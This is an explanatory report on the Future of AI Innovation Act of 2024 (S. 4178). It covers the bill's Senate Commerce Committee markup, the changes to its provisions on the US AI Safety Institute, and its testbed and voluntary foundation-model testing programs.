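# The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 and its Senate Commerce Committee markup

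## The institute, the sponsors and the path to the July 2024 markup

The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024 (S. 4178) was a Senate bill that would have written the US AI Safety Institute into law. The institute develops tests and guidance for artificial intelligence, and the executive branch had set it up in 2023 without an act of Congress. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, and Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, led the bill. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version on July 31, 2024, and sent it to the full Senate on December 18, but the Senate never voted on it. The sponsors introduced a new version in February 2026.

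Besides the institute, the bill dealt with testbeds (facilities for rigorous, repeatable testing of a technology), prize competitions, the release of government data and cooperation with allied countries. The standards that the institute helped write would have been voluntary.

### An institute without a statute

The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and helps industries agree on technical standards. NIST is not a regulator and cannot fine a company or keep a product off the market, so its influence depends on whether others choose to use its work. In 2023 it issued the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance to help organizations identify and manage the risks of their AI systems.

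On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a long list of instructions about AI. NIST was to lead on many of the guidance documents, as Nextgov reported in *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023). The order gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) and guidelines for red-teaming, which is structured adversarial testing of an AI system to find its flaws. The deadline was July 26, 2024, five days before the committee took up S. 4178.

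The Commerce Department announced the institute separately from the order, on November 1, 2023, while Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo was at an international AI safety summit in Bletchley Park, England. It was to support the work that the order had assigned to the department. According to MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute*, this meant helping to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content through watermarks, and giving researchers places to test for emerging risks. Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, as NIST announced in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. A year after the order, the department had a staffed institute and a consortium of about 280 members working on AI safety.

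The order and the institute were closely linked but separate executive acts, so a president who revoked the order would not automatically have closed the institute. People on both sides of the later argument over S. 4178 sometimes spoke as if the two were the same thing or unrelated.

### What a statute adds, and what it does not

By the summer of 2024 the institute had a director and a staff, but no law established it. A commerce secretary had created it, and a successor could rename, redirect or close it without Congress. In 2025 Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (Axios, 2026) described as a move by the new administration. If S. 4178 had been law by then, the institute's name and functions would have remained in the United States Code until Congress changed them.

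A statute also gives officials duties that Congress can hold them to and powers they can cite if their authority is questioned. Axios reported shortly before the bill was introduced that it would authorize the institute to hire full-time staff. Even with a statute, an administration that dislikes an agency can choose its leaders, reorder its priorities and ask Congress to cut its budget.

A statute of this kind also does not supply money. Congress normally establishes and funds programs in two steps. An authorization act creates or continues a program, states its purpose, and often names a sum that Congress may later spend on it. An appropriations act, from a different committee, then lets the agency draw funds from the Treasury. The amount appropriated can differ widely from the amount authorized, and an authorized program can receive nothing.

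By May 2024, Congress had still not provided all the money it had authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law on semiconductors and research. That month the Senate AI Working Group, made up of Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, who had convened it, and Senators Young, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich, published a roadmap for AI legislation. The group recommended full funding for the act's outstanding accounts, as the Computing Research Association noted in *Bipartisan Group of Senators Release Legislative Roadmap Report on Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024). It also asked the executive branch and the Appropriations Committee to bring federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year. S. 4178 was an authorizing bill, so its passage would have authorized the institute but left its funding to the appropriators.

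### The sponsors and their earlier law

Cantwell and Young introduced the bill on April 18, 2024, with John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. All four sat on the Commerce Committee, which Cantwell chaired. Lawyers at Covington & Burling, writing on the blog Inside Global Tech, thought the sponsors gave the bill some weight because Cantwell was a powerful chair and Young was a Republican in Schumer's AI group. They were less certain that Congress would agree on the details of any significant AI bill before its term ended.

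The bill's four sponsors were plainly drawn to different parts of it. In the joint release, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill*, both Democrats named the AI Safety Institute and neither Republican did. Young spoke of partnerships and voluntary standards. Blackburn praised the national laboratories, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the bill's plan to identify regulations that hold AI back. Both Republicans had still sponsored a bill that established the institute, so the omission does not show that they were unenthusiastic about it.

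Cantwell and Young had also written a predecessor to the bill, the FUTURE of AI Act, which the law firm DLA Piper dates to 2020 in *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). That law created the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts who make recommendations to the government. The sponsors said they had drafted provisions of S. 4178 from the panel's reports, but they specified only one, a plan for scientific and academic institutions in several countries to do AI research together. It is harder to tell from their account how much else came from the panel.

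By the day of the markup, the committee was also naming New Mexico Democrat Ben Ray Luján, Mississippi Republican Roger Wicker and Arizona independent Kyrsten Sinema among the bill's leaders. The U.S. Senate's record of the reported *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) adds Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Schumer. That made nine sponsors, with four Democrats, four Republicans and one independent. They now included three of the four members of the Working Group, among them Schumer, who as majority leader had the largest say over what reached the Senate floor.

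### Three months of delay

After a senator introduces a bill, it normally goes to the committee that handles its subject. The committee may then hold a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills never get a markup, but the committee confirmed one for S. 4178, scheduled for May 1, within eight days of the bill's introduction.

S. 4178 shared that agenda with a bill that was much harder to pass, Cantwell's Spectrum and National Security Act. The 108-page draft would have restored the Federal Communications Commission's power to auction radio frequencies and spent some of the proceeds on an internet subsidy for poorer households. By the evening of April 30, senators had filed 24 amendments to it. That night the committee pulled the spectrum bill and the 12 other measures on the agenda, including S. 4178. Cantwell told reporters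 the next day that the amendments would have taken too long to work through, according to Communications Daily's *Cantwell Eyes Potential Changes to Spectrum and National Security Act* (2024). John Thune, a South Dakota Republican on the committee, said she withdrew everything because she knew Republicans had problems with the spectrum bill.

Six weeks later, Axios attributed the markup's delay to a bill to reauthorize the Federal Aviation Administration in *Senate Commerce scheduling delays tech action* (2024). The aviation bill was before the Senate that week, but the spectrum explanation is stronger because Cantwell and Thune agreed on it at the time, though they were on opposite sides of the dispute. Young, who had good reason to want the real obstacle removed, also told Axios in June that the spectrum negotiations had delayed the AI bills.

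Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the committee, complained about the May cancellation, saying that all but one of the measures "would have moved unanimously by voice vote" and that every member had been ready to pass the bipartisan bills by consent. S. 4178 was one of those bills, but by the end of July Cruz wanted to replace its entire text. He may have been speaking loosely in May, or may not yet have looked closely at the bill. Taken at face value, his remark means that an argument about radio frequencies kept the committee from approving S. 4178 by voice vote that month.

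The next reported date, May 22, also passed without a markup of AI bills. Sources had given Axios that date in mid-May for its *Scoop* (2024) on the committee's AI plans, but a committee spokesperson said at the time that nothing was scheduled, and the committee never gave formal notice of such a meeting. Cantwell then postponed a June markup of the spectrum bill after the Commerce and Defense departments reached a late agreement on its text. One Senate aide accused Republicans, who disliked that agreement, of "throwing sand in the gears." Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, complained of markups that appeared on the calendar with 15 minutes' notice and then vanished. Several Republicans blamed Schumer, the majority leader, whose spokeswoman replied that he wanted the AI bills out of committee as quickly as possible.

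After a hearing on July 11, Cantwell said the committee would mark up some AI bills at the end of the month but did not say which, Axios reported in *Senate Commerce tries to boost AI and privacy before August recess* (2024). The markup took place on July 31, thirteen weeks after the first scheduled date, with the August recess about to begin and a presidential election in November.

### The markup of July 31

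The committee worked from a substitute that Cantwell and Young offered, rather than from the bill as introduced in April. A substitute is an amendment that replaces a bill's whole text, and sponsors often use one to fold in changes negotiated since introduction. Other members then propose amendments to the substitute, as Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, did in a set of proposals preserved in the committee's papers. The heading on his proposals presents them as amendments to the Cantwell-Young amendment. S. 4178 therefore has three versions: the introduced text, the substitute, and the reported text, which is the substitute with the changes that the committee adopted.

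Democrats held a majority on the committee, with 14 seats counting Sinema. The party-line votes that day were 14 to 12, including one on a Cruz amendment to S. 4178 (Communications Daily, 2024). Democrats could therefore defeat any amendment if they voted together.

The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) results show that S. 4178 passed by voice vote, in which members call out "aye" or "no" together and the chair judges which side has won. Unlike a roll call, a voice vote does not record how each member voted, so the result does not show that every member supported the bill. Opponents had little reason to demand a roll call because they could expect to lose it, with 14 members on the majority side and three Republican cosponsors on the committee. A senator who disliked the bill could let it pass without going on record against it.

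DLA Piper counted ten AI measures among the 33 bills on the agenda, and the committee approved all ten. Only the CREATE AI Act, which would have authorized a national computing resource for AI researchers, went to a roll call on final approval, and it passed 19 to 7. Two other bills would have given NIST work similar to the institute's. The VET AI Act, from Hickenlooper and the West Virginia Republican Shelley Moore Capito, called for specifications for outside evaluators who check companies' AI systems, and the TEST AI Act dealt with NIST's testbeds. The committee also approved a bill by Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on transparency and accountability for high-impact uses of AI.

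The remaining bills concerned AI scholarships, training for small businesses, US participation in standards bodies, a public awareness campaign, and the publication of intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the subject's consent. Cruz was a sponsor of the last, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The committee approved five of the ten AI bills, including that one, in a single voice vote that also covered measures on sea turtles, hotel fees and illegally caught red snapper, but voted on S. 4178 separately.

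The committee approved S. 4178 on July 31 and ordered it reported, but Cantwell did not formally report it to the Senate until December 18, with an amendment in the nature of a substitute (Congressional Record, 2024). According to the bill tracker The Lobby News, the bill went onto the Senate's calendar without a written committee report. Such reports usually explain the purpose of each section, so readers have to rely on the bill's text and the senators' public statements instead.

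The final date in the timeline below is that of S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| November 1, 2023 | The Commerce Department announces the AI Safety Institute |
| April 18, 2024 | Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn introduce S. 4178 |
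| April 30, 2024 | The committee pulls the bill from the next day's markup |
| July 31, 2024 | The committee amends and approves the bill |
| December 18, 2024 | Cantwell reports the bill to the full Senate |
| January 2025 | The 118th Congress ends; President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 2025 | Secretary Lutnick renames the institute CAISI |
| February 26, 2026 | The four original sponsors introduce S. 3952 |

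## The sponsors' case: a statutory institute for voluntary standards

The sponsors argued for S. 4178 mainly as a way to maintain American leadership in AI. When they introduced it in April 2024, they said foreign adversaries and competitors were investing heavily in a global race to develop AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. To keep the United States ahead, they proposed that government, companies and universities work together on standards. Young expected this to "ensure a fertile environment for AI innovation while accounting for potential risks." Hickenlooper wanted the institute to develop research and standards "without compromising our position at the forefront of this technology."

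A standard in this sense is often a shared way of measuring something. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization, gave an example on the day of the markup while interviewing Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, for CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). Suppose the European Union requires an AI system to score ten on safety and the United States accepts a five. A company can manage that difference if both measure the score in the same way. Otherwise, it needs separate technical methods and compliance staff for each market. Kelly agreed that this kind of alignment was one of the results she wanted from working with other countries' institutes.

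The sponsors did not explain in much detail how voluntary standards would make American companies more competitive. Kelly said that safety promotes trust, trust promotes adoption, and adoption drives innovation. That is plausible, though neither she nor the sponsors offered much evidence for it. Allen raised the obvious objection that companies already have a reason to make their products safe, since customers prefer safe products. Kelly replied that federal agencies have expertise to offer the companies, such as the defense and intelligence agencies' knowledge of cyberattacks and the Energy Department's knowledge of biological risks. She added that laboratories, research institutes and nonprofits were publishing different standards, and that the field needed a single best one.

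Kelly's point about expertise is more persuasive, because a company cannot easily acquire the government's classified knowledge of weapons, whereas an industry group could agree on common standards by itself. But both points are reasons for having the institute, which already existed. Cantwell made the case for a statute on the day of the markup, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. She said that the bill "codifies", or writes into law, an institute that was already developing voluntary guidelines and tests for advanced AI. Whether the bill would have done that depends on its section 101, which changed a great deal between April and July.

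### Section 101 before and after the markup

The Senate's official print of the reported bill contains both versions, with the introduced text marked as deleted and the reported text after it. The committee published no written report, so readers can only infer the reasons for most of the changes.

| Subject | Introduced text | Reported text |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the law | Free-standing section | New section 22B of the NIST Act |
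| Deadline for the institute | One year | 90 days |
| Mission | Help others develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI; help federal agencies use AI; promote standards, long-term advances and innovation | Help others develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI |
| Leadership | A director who reports to the head of NIST | No separate director |
| List of functions | 20 items, introduced by "are as follows" | 7 items, introduced by "include the following" |
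| Evaluation | Regular benchmarking and capability evaluations, with red-teaming where appropriate | Assessment of AI systems and support for red-teaming |
| Measurement research | Safety, reliability, security, capabilities, interpretability, privacy and related properties | Not listed |
| Harmful incidents | Guidelines to help agencies track them; data sharing with allies | Not listed |
| Reports to Congress on the consortium | One, within two years | One every year |
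| Foreign governments | No gifts from them | No access for entities under certain governments' control |
| New enforcement authority | None | None |
| Limit on specially hired experts across NIST | 30, until December 30, 2035 | 30, until December 30, 2035 (moved to section 302) |

NIST could already work on AI safety without S. 4178. Section 22A of the NIST Act, which Congress passed in the defense authorization act of January 2021, directs the agency to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and to develop the AI Risk Management Framework. It also allows NIST's director to support measurement research on the "safety and robustness" of AI systems and to set up testbeds. The bill's new section 22B would have required NIST to have an institute for some of that work.

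Section 22A also authorizes spending on NIST's AI work, rising from $64 million in fiscal year 2021 to $93.7 million in 2025. Neither version of section 101 specified an amount for the institute. For comparison, Allen put the British AI Safety Institute's budget at £50 million a year, or about $65 million.

The shorter deadline made sense by July, since NIST already had an institute with a director and staff. It also fixed an oddity in the introduced text, which gave NIST 180 days to set up a consortium to support the institute but a year to set up the institute.

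The change to the leadership was more significant. The introduced text required the head of NIST to appoint a director of the institute, who would report directly to the head of NIST and have power to hire staff, sign contracts and accept gifts. Section 22B gives its duties to "the Director," meaning the director of NIST. NIST could still have appointed someone to run the institute, as it had with Kelly, but no law would have required it to. The drafters seem to have missed one reference, because section 104 of the reported text still mentions a "Director of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute."

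Losing the powers to hire and sign contracts probably mattered less than losing the director. Section 22A already lets NIST make contracts, grants and cooperative agreements, and the commerce secretary has a general power to appoint NIST's employees.

Section 22B kept the first part of the mission in the bill as introduced, which was to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for the "robust assessment" of AI systems. It dropped the parts about helping federal agencies use AI and about promoting standards, long-term advances and innovation. None of the dropped parts mentioned safety, and some were about promoting the technology, so the narrower mission was not a retreat from safety. Section 22B also added that the best practices could contribute to the work of standards development organizations, where companies and other experts agree on technical specifications. Those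 organizations would not have been required to use them.

### From "safe" to "reliable and secure"

The cuts that did affect safety were in the list of functions. The introduced text directed the institute to develop guidelines and practices for the "safe development, deployment, and use" of AI. Section 22B changed this to best practices for "reliable and secure" development, deployment and use. It made a similar change to the institute's work on blue-teaming, which means looking for weaknesses in a system's defenses and helping its owner fix them. The institute was originally to work with industry "to address risks and negative impacts," but under section 22B it was to address the "reliability" of AI systems. The word "safety" appears in section 22B only in the names of the institute and its consortium.

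Reliability, safety and security overlap, but they mean different things. A model could give accurate, consistent instructions for making a dangerous pathogen and be well protected against hackers. It would be reliable and, in the cybersecurity sense, secure, but few people would call it safe. Congress had already listed the three as separate items in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, in a codified provision on standards for "safe and trustworthy" AI.

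The effect of the change would have depended on whether whoever ran NIST wanted a broad program or a narrow one. "Secure" could have been read to include national security, which would cover much of the work on weapons and cyberattacks, or to mean cybersecurity alone. The old wording left less room for the narrow reading.

The testing provisions changed similarly. Under the introduced text, the institute was to work with other agencies and private organizations to build testing environments and "perform regular benchmarking and capability evaluations." A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. Section 22B has no equivalent provision and instead lists "assessing" AI systems and "supporting" red-teaming.

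"Assess" and "evaluate" mean much the same thing in ordinary English, so changing the verb would not have stopped the institute from testing models. The bigger loss is that the new wording does not require regular testing or specify that it should cover capabilities. "Supporting" is also vaguer than "performing," because an institute could support red-teaming by doing it, publishing advice on it, or helping a company's own team.

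The drafters also shortened the definition of red-teaming by removing the examples of what testers might look for, including harmful outputs, undesirable behavior and risks of misuse. This probably had little legal effect, since "structured adversarial testing" still covers all of them.

Some of the other deletions removed requirements that there was little reason to keep. The bill as introduced required the institute to add guidelines on generative AI to the AI Risk Management Framework and to write a companion to the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's guidance on building software securely. Kelly told CSIS that final versions of both documents had come out on the Friday before the markup.

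That explanation does not account for the other deletions. The committee also dropped guidelines to help agencies track incidents in which AI systems cause harm, and guidelines on protecting privacy and other rights and on documenting datasets and models. It also removed tests of how foundation models affect the systems that other developers build on them, for example after further training. Section 22B still defines "foundation model" but never uses the term again.

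Most of the drafters' additions were about security. The institute's advice on protecting the systems used to train AI would now cover physical as well as digital security, attacks by foreign adversaries, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.

The deletions took away duties more than powers. The introduced list of functions was closed, but the word "include" in section 22B makes the shorter list open, so the institute could have done related work that the list omits. Section 22A would also still have allowed NIST to research AI safety. This is a reasonable defense of the shorter list, but duties are much of what a statute adds, and the institute would not have been required to do the omitted work.

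### The consortium, component tests and foreign control

The consortium also existed before the bill. NIST had created it in February 2024, and its members included AI developers, universities, civil society groups, and companies in fields such as health care and finance. By July it had task forces on biosecurity, safeguards for AI models, and wider use of the AI Risk Management Framework. Kelly valued it as a source of expertise and a way to get the institute's guidance adopted.

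Section 22B would have required a consortium with a similarly broad membership that was also meant to include evaluators, the people who test AI systems. The head of NIST would have had to consult it at least once a quarter and report to Congress every year on its members' contributions. The section would not have required NIST to follow the consortium's advice, or the annual reports to cover what the institute had learned about AI systems.

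Both versions also told NIST to support voluntary standards for testing the components of AI systems, which is useful because a fault can come from several places. A model may give bad answers because its training data were poor, for instance, or because someone tampered with the computers it runs on. The possible subjects were:

- the physical infrastructure for training AI and for running it, including cloud services
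- the data for training models and for evaluating them
- fully or partly trained models, and the software built from them
- in the reported text only, "human-in-the-loop" testing, in which people take part in the test

NIST would have had to contribute to such standards, but its director could have chosen which of these subjects to address. The standards would have been "consensus-based," so NIST could not have imposed its own draft on the other participants.

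The ban on foreign-controlled entities was new in the reported text. It would have denied all of the institute's resources to organizations that certain foreign governments own, control or influence. The bill takes its list of countries from a defense procurement law, which names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. NIST would have worked with other agencies on criteria for deciding which organizations the ban covered. These would have included organizations that a government had the power to influence, even if it was not using that power at the time.

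The bill does not define the "resources" covered by the ban. The ban clearly covers the institute's testing facilities and staff, but it is hard to see how NIST could apply it to guidelines that anyone can download. The definition of influence is also narrower than the general language suggests. It applies only if the foreign government's power could lead to unauthorized access to classified information or harm the performance of a contract involving such information. That test suits a defense contractor, but a state-influenced AI company with no contact with classified information could argue that it fell outside the definition. NIST's criteria would have had to settle the point.

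### No new enforcement power, and 30 experts

Both versions of section 101 state that they give the head of NIST no new enforcement authority. NIST would therefore have remained a non-regulatory agency, and companies could have ignored the institute's guidelines without a penalty from NIST. The institute would have based its assessments on public or voluntarily provided information, and section 22B would have protected what companies marked as confidential.

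President Biden's executive order required companies that trained models with more than about 10²⁶ computing operations to report those models and their red-teaming results to the government. The institute did not run this program. Kelly explained that it belonged to the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, which had authority for it under the Defense Production Act. Section 101 would not have transferred that authority to NIST.

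A voluntary standard can still put pressure on companies. Allen imagined a bank's chief technology officer reading the institute's guidance and then asking Google or Microsoft to show that they follow it before the bank buys their AI. Kelly agreed, and said the federal government could use the guidance the same way when considering a purchase. The sponsors were right that the bill gave the institute no power to compel anyone, but the clause on enforcement would not have stopped buyers from making such demands, or a state legislature or another federal agency from writing NIST's standards into its own rules.

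Under the U.S. Code, the commerce secretary can already hire scientific, engineering and professional staff for NIST without following the usual federal rules on appointments and pay, and can pay them as much as the vice president. NIST may appoint no more than 15 people this way, and the power expires in August 2027, five years after Congress created it. S. 4178's provision on technical experts would have raised the limit to 30 people and extended the power to December 30, 2035.

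The limit of 30 applies only to specially appointed experts. The same section of the code lets the secretary appoint other employees as NIST needs them, with no limit on their number. Because the limit of 30 covers NIST as a whole, the institute would not have been guaranteed all 30 experts. The introduced text allowed the institute's own director to make these special appointments. The reported text moved the provision from section 101 to a separate section that does not mention the institute, so NIST could have used the extra places for experts in any field.

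The extra places would still have helped the institute, which was competing with AI companies for staff. Its head of safety was Paul Christiano, whom Kelly described as one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgments of their answers. Kelly said the institute was also recruiting top researchers from MIT and Stanford. Allen pointed out that such people could earn far more in the private sector.

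### Would the bill have codified the institute as it was?

When NIST published the institute's strategy in May 2024, it said the institute would address problems including the lack of standard metrics for the most advanced AI and underdeveloped testing methods. Two months later, Kelly described the institute's work as testing, guidance and research, each informing the others. She said it focused on "frontier" models, the most capable ones, and on any model that showed a substantial increase in capabilities.

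The institute was building tests to run on new models before their release, and Kelly said that all the leading developers had committed to work with it. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that set terms for it to receive each company's major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

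Section 22B would have allowed this work, because testing a model is one way to assess it and a company that grants access by agreement is providing information voluntarily. But the section does not mention frontier models, capabilities or testing before release. The bill as introduced did not mention testing before release either, though it included regular capability evaluations, which were much closer to what the institute was doing.

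The match is better for guidance, but uneven. Section 22B specifically covers methods for detecting and labeling AI-generated content, on which the institute planned to publish best practices later that year. It less clearly covers the institute's main publication of July 2024, a draft on how developers can prevent the misuse of advanced models. NIST described the draft as dealing with risks to security and to "national public health or safety," and Kelly mentioned cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Advice on these subjects fits naturally under "safe" development, but it fits under "reliable and secure" development only if "secure" has a broad meaning. The only research task in section 22B is helping to make research compatible across countries, so the institute's own research would have continued to depend on section 22A.

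The bill would have given the institute's foreign partnerships a basis in law. Section 22B would have directed the institute to work with its foreign counterparts on making research and standards compatible, and to coordinate with allies on building places to test AI. In May 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed in Seoul to form a network of AI safety institutes. Kelly hoped the network would share research, agree on testing methods and perhaps run joint tests.

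Cantwell's claim is therefore accurate about the institute's existence, name, consortium and work with allies, but it overstates the institute's testing and research. The committee's summaries made this harder to notice. In April, the committee said the institute would develop benchmarks, evaluations and standards for documenting AI systems. In July, it promised "measurement science" and "rigorous testing for advanced AI models and systems," although the new text no longer listed measurement research or regular capability evaluations among the institute's functions.

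Section 102 of the bill would have required a program in which companies could volunteer their foundation models for testing. The introduced text put the institute's director in charge of NIST's part in that program, but the reported text gave it to the heads of NIST and the Energy Department and did not mention the institute. If the reported text had become law, a later administration could have kept the institute, consulted the consortium every quarter and published advice on watermarks, while ending the institute's own pre-release tests of frontier models. It would have been hard to show that this violated section 22B.

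## Testbeds and voluntary tests of AI models

Section 102 would have set up a testbed program for AI systems of all kinds. Companies could have volunteered their foundation models for testing in the program. Developers train these models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. Sections 103 to 105 covered materials science, the terms on which agencies would share resources, and a report to Congress.

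The sponsors' April summary, which the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024) reposted, proposed testbeds for two purposes. Scientists would evaluate AI models, and they would also use AI to study other subjects and make discoveries that would help the American economy. The American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, was referring to the first purpose when it described the testbeds as facilities staffed with experts who evaluate models.

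The substitute changed these sections about as much as it changed section 101.

| Subject | Introduced text | Reported text |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the testbed program | Head of NIST, coordinating with the Energy Department | Heads of NIST and the Energy Department jointly |
| Deadline for starting | 180 days | One year |
| Use of national laboratories' resources | Required | Allowed |
| Who may volunteer a model | Vendors of foundation models | Those vendors, and vendors of AI agents and robots that contain such models |
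| Content of the voluntary tests | Seven listed activities | Not specified |
| Public reports on those tests | Optional | Not mentioned |
| Companies' confidential material | No duty to disclose it | No duty to disclose it, limits on access, and an exemption from public-records requests |
| Payment for laboratory resources | Not specified | Reimbursement, with a possible waiver |
| Materials science testbed | Required | Optional use of the main program |
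| End date | None | Seven years after enactment |

### Joint control by NIST and the Energy Department

Section 102 would have let the testbed program use the advanced computers, existing testbeds and expert staff of the Energy Department's national laboratories. Other federal laboratories, private companies and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, could also have contributed. The program would have had to use existing solutions wherever practicable, so it might not have needed new facilities.

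Under the reported text, the head of NIST and the secretary of energy would have had to agree on how to run the program, and section 102 gave them no way to settle disagreements. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table*, an analysis by a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, recommended putting one official in charge, such as the head of NIST. That would have been simpler, but much of the work on nuclear and biological threats would probably have been done in the Energy Department's laboratories, so the secretary had good reason to want more than a consulting role.

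Section 104 included other protections for the Energy Department. NIST and other users would have had to reimburse it for its laboratories' computers, testbeds and staff time. The Commerce Department and NSF could not have used the bill to spend the Energy Department's money, and the Energy Department's own AI research program would have continued unchanged. These terms look like the result of a negotiation between the Commerce and Energy Departments or their supporters in Congress, though no committee report confirms this.

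The same section required the secretary of commerce to prevent duplication between the program's work and that of the national laboratories or "relevant industries." This was presumably meant to avoid waste, but duplication can be useful in testing. If a company has already tested its own model for dangerous abilities, a government test of the same abilities is in a sense a duplicate, but it can check the company's results. The Future of Life Institute valued the program because it could test models without a company's conflicts of interest. Officials could have interpreted the clause to allow repeat tests, but a company that disliked one could have cited the clause to object.

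### What the program had to test first

Both versions gave priority to the same security threats:

- AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks autonomously
- vulnerabilities in AI software and in other software
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and threats to critical infrastructure and energy security

Under the reported text, either the head of NIST or the secretary of energy could have added to this list. They could also have set up classified testbeds at the national laboratories, or used existing ones, if necessary. Classified testbeds would be needed, for example, to check a model's advice on building nuclear weapons. Testers can judge whether that advice is correct only if they know the right answer, and the government keeps much of that knowledge secret.

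The wording around the list changed. Under the introduced text, NIST was to look for situations in which people could deploy an AI system "in a way that poses security risks." Under the reported text, NIST and the Energy Department were to identify "security vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence systems." A vulnerability usually means a weakness that an attacker can exploit, such as a way to steal a model or make it malfunction. Like "secure" in section 22B, the term does not clearly cover a model that gives dangerous advice. But the list still includes offensive cyber capabilities and biological threats, so the program would almost certainly have had to consider what models might help people do.

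Both texts also dealt with AI systems that are trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, and can be useful for designing genes. The reported text added that the concern was systems that could contribute to a pandemic or a biological weapon. Section 102 would have required officials only to consider whether the program's tests applied to such systems, so it would not have guaranteed that anyone tested them.

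To make testing practical, the program had to develop automated, reproducible tests where it could and study how to run them with less computing power. The reported text also required it, where practicable, to develop tests that needed high, medium and low amounts of computation. Tests that needed little computation could have helped universities and small companies that cannot afford to test a large model at length.

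Section 102 required NIST and the Energy Department to assess, within three years of the program's start, how well it encouraged collaboration and how it affected the use of AI by government and business. Neither measure covers whether the tests were accurate or found anything dangerous.

The TEST AI Act would have overlapped with this program. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024), the bill would have required NIST and the Energy Department to run a pilot program to test AI systems' vulnerability. If it had become law first, section 102 would have let the agencies use that pilot instead of building another program.

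### The shorter program for foundation models

In the introduced text, the voluntary tests would have measured foundation models against NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST was to test the models regularly for accuracy, efficacy and bias, and to study their capabilities, limitations and unexpected behaviors. It was also to identify situations in which the models could pose risks, set performance criteria for particular uses, help developers run their own evaluations, and coordinate public evaluations. Finally, it was to publish reports for a general audience if the officials in charge considered it appropriate.

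The reported text deleted all seven and the reference to the framework, keeping only the requirement to give companies an opportunity to test models that work with text, images, audio, video or software code. NIST and the Energy Department could still have run most of the deleted tests, because the wider program covered AI systems' capabilities and limitations. But they could also have met the requirement with a much smaller program. Public reports had always been optional, so deleting them mainly removed encouragement to publish. Bias testing was a bigger loss, because the introduced text had required it and the reported section 102 did not mention it.

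Under the reported text, companies that sell AI agents or robots containing foundation models could "voluntarily test foundation models." Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, often in several steps and with access to other software. The addition of agents and robots is narrow because the wording does not cover tests of the whole agent or robot, whose risks may depend on the tools it can use or the objects it can move. The wider testbed program could have tested whole systems, so this gap mattered mainly to companies that wanted a place in the voluntary program.

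### Materials science and the progress report

As introduced, section 103 required the Commerce and Energy departments to build a testbed for identifying, testing and making new materials. It would have used AI, robotics and autonomous laboratories, in which machines carry out experiments with little human help. The reported text allowed but did not require the departments to use the main testbed program for this work, and added energy storage to its purposes. The committee also dropped the original section 104, a separate plan for NSF and the Energy Department to make scientific discoveries with AI.

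The introduced bill required the AI Safety Institute's director to report to Congress within a year on the institute and the testbeds. Section 105 of the reported bill instead required the head of NIST to report, and only on the testbeds. The report had to describe the reimbursement agreements, their total cost, and the projects' schedules and expected products, but not what any test had found. It was due one year after enactment, which was also the deadline for starting the program, so there might have been very little to report.

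### A biological-risk test under the reported text

A company about to release a foundation model may want to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company can volunteer the model for testing under section 102.

NIST and the Energy Department would be jointly responsible for the test. Biologists at a national laboratory might ask the model for help with each step of a dangerous procedure and judge whether its answers would work. If the questions themselves revealed dangerous secrets, the laboratory could run the test in a classified facility. The company might then need employees with security clearances to learn the details of its own model's results, a problem Section 102 did not address.

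NIST would normally have had to reimburse the Energy Department for the laboratory's computers and staff. The bill did not provide money for this or say whether NIST could charge the company, so NIST would have needed to use its ordinary budget or get a new appropriation. A shortage could have limited the number of tests. The Congressional Budget Office did not estimate what the bill's programs would cost if Congress funded them.

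Section 104 let "the Secretary" waive reimbursement but did not define the term. Section 102 defined it as the secretary of energy, but only for that section. The waiver had to serve the missions of the Commerce Department, which suggests that section 104 meant the secretary of commerce. If so, the department that owed the money could have excused itself from paying, and the laboratory would have borne the cost. That seems to conflict with the rule against Commerce using the Energy Department's money.

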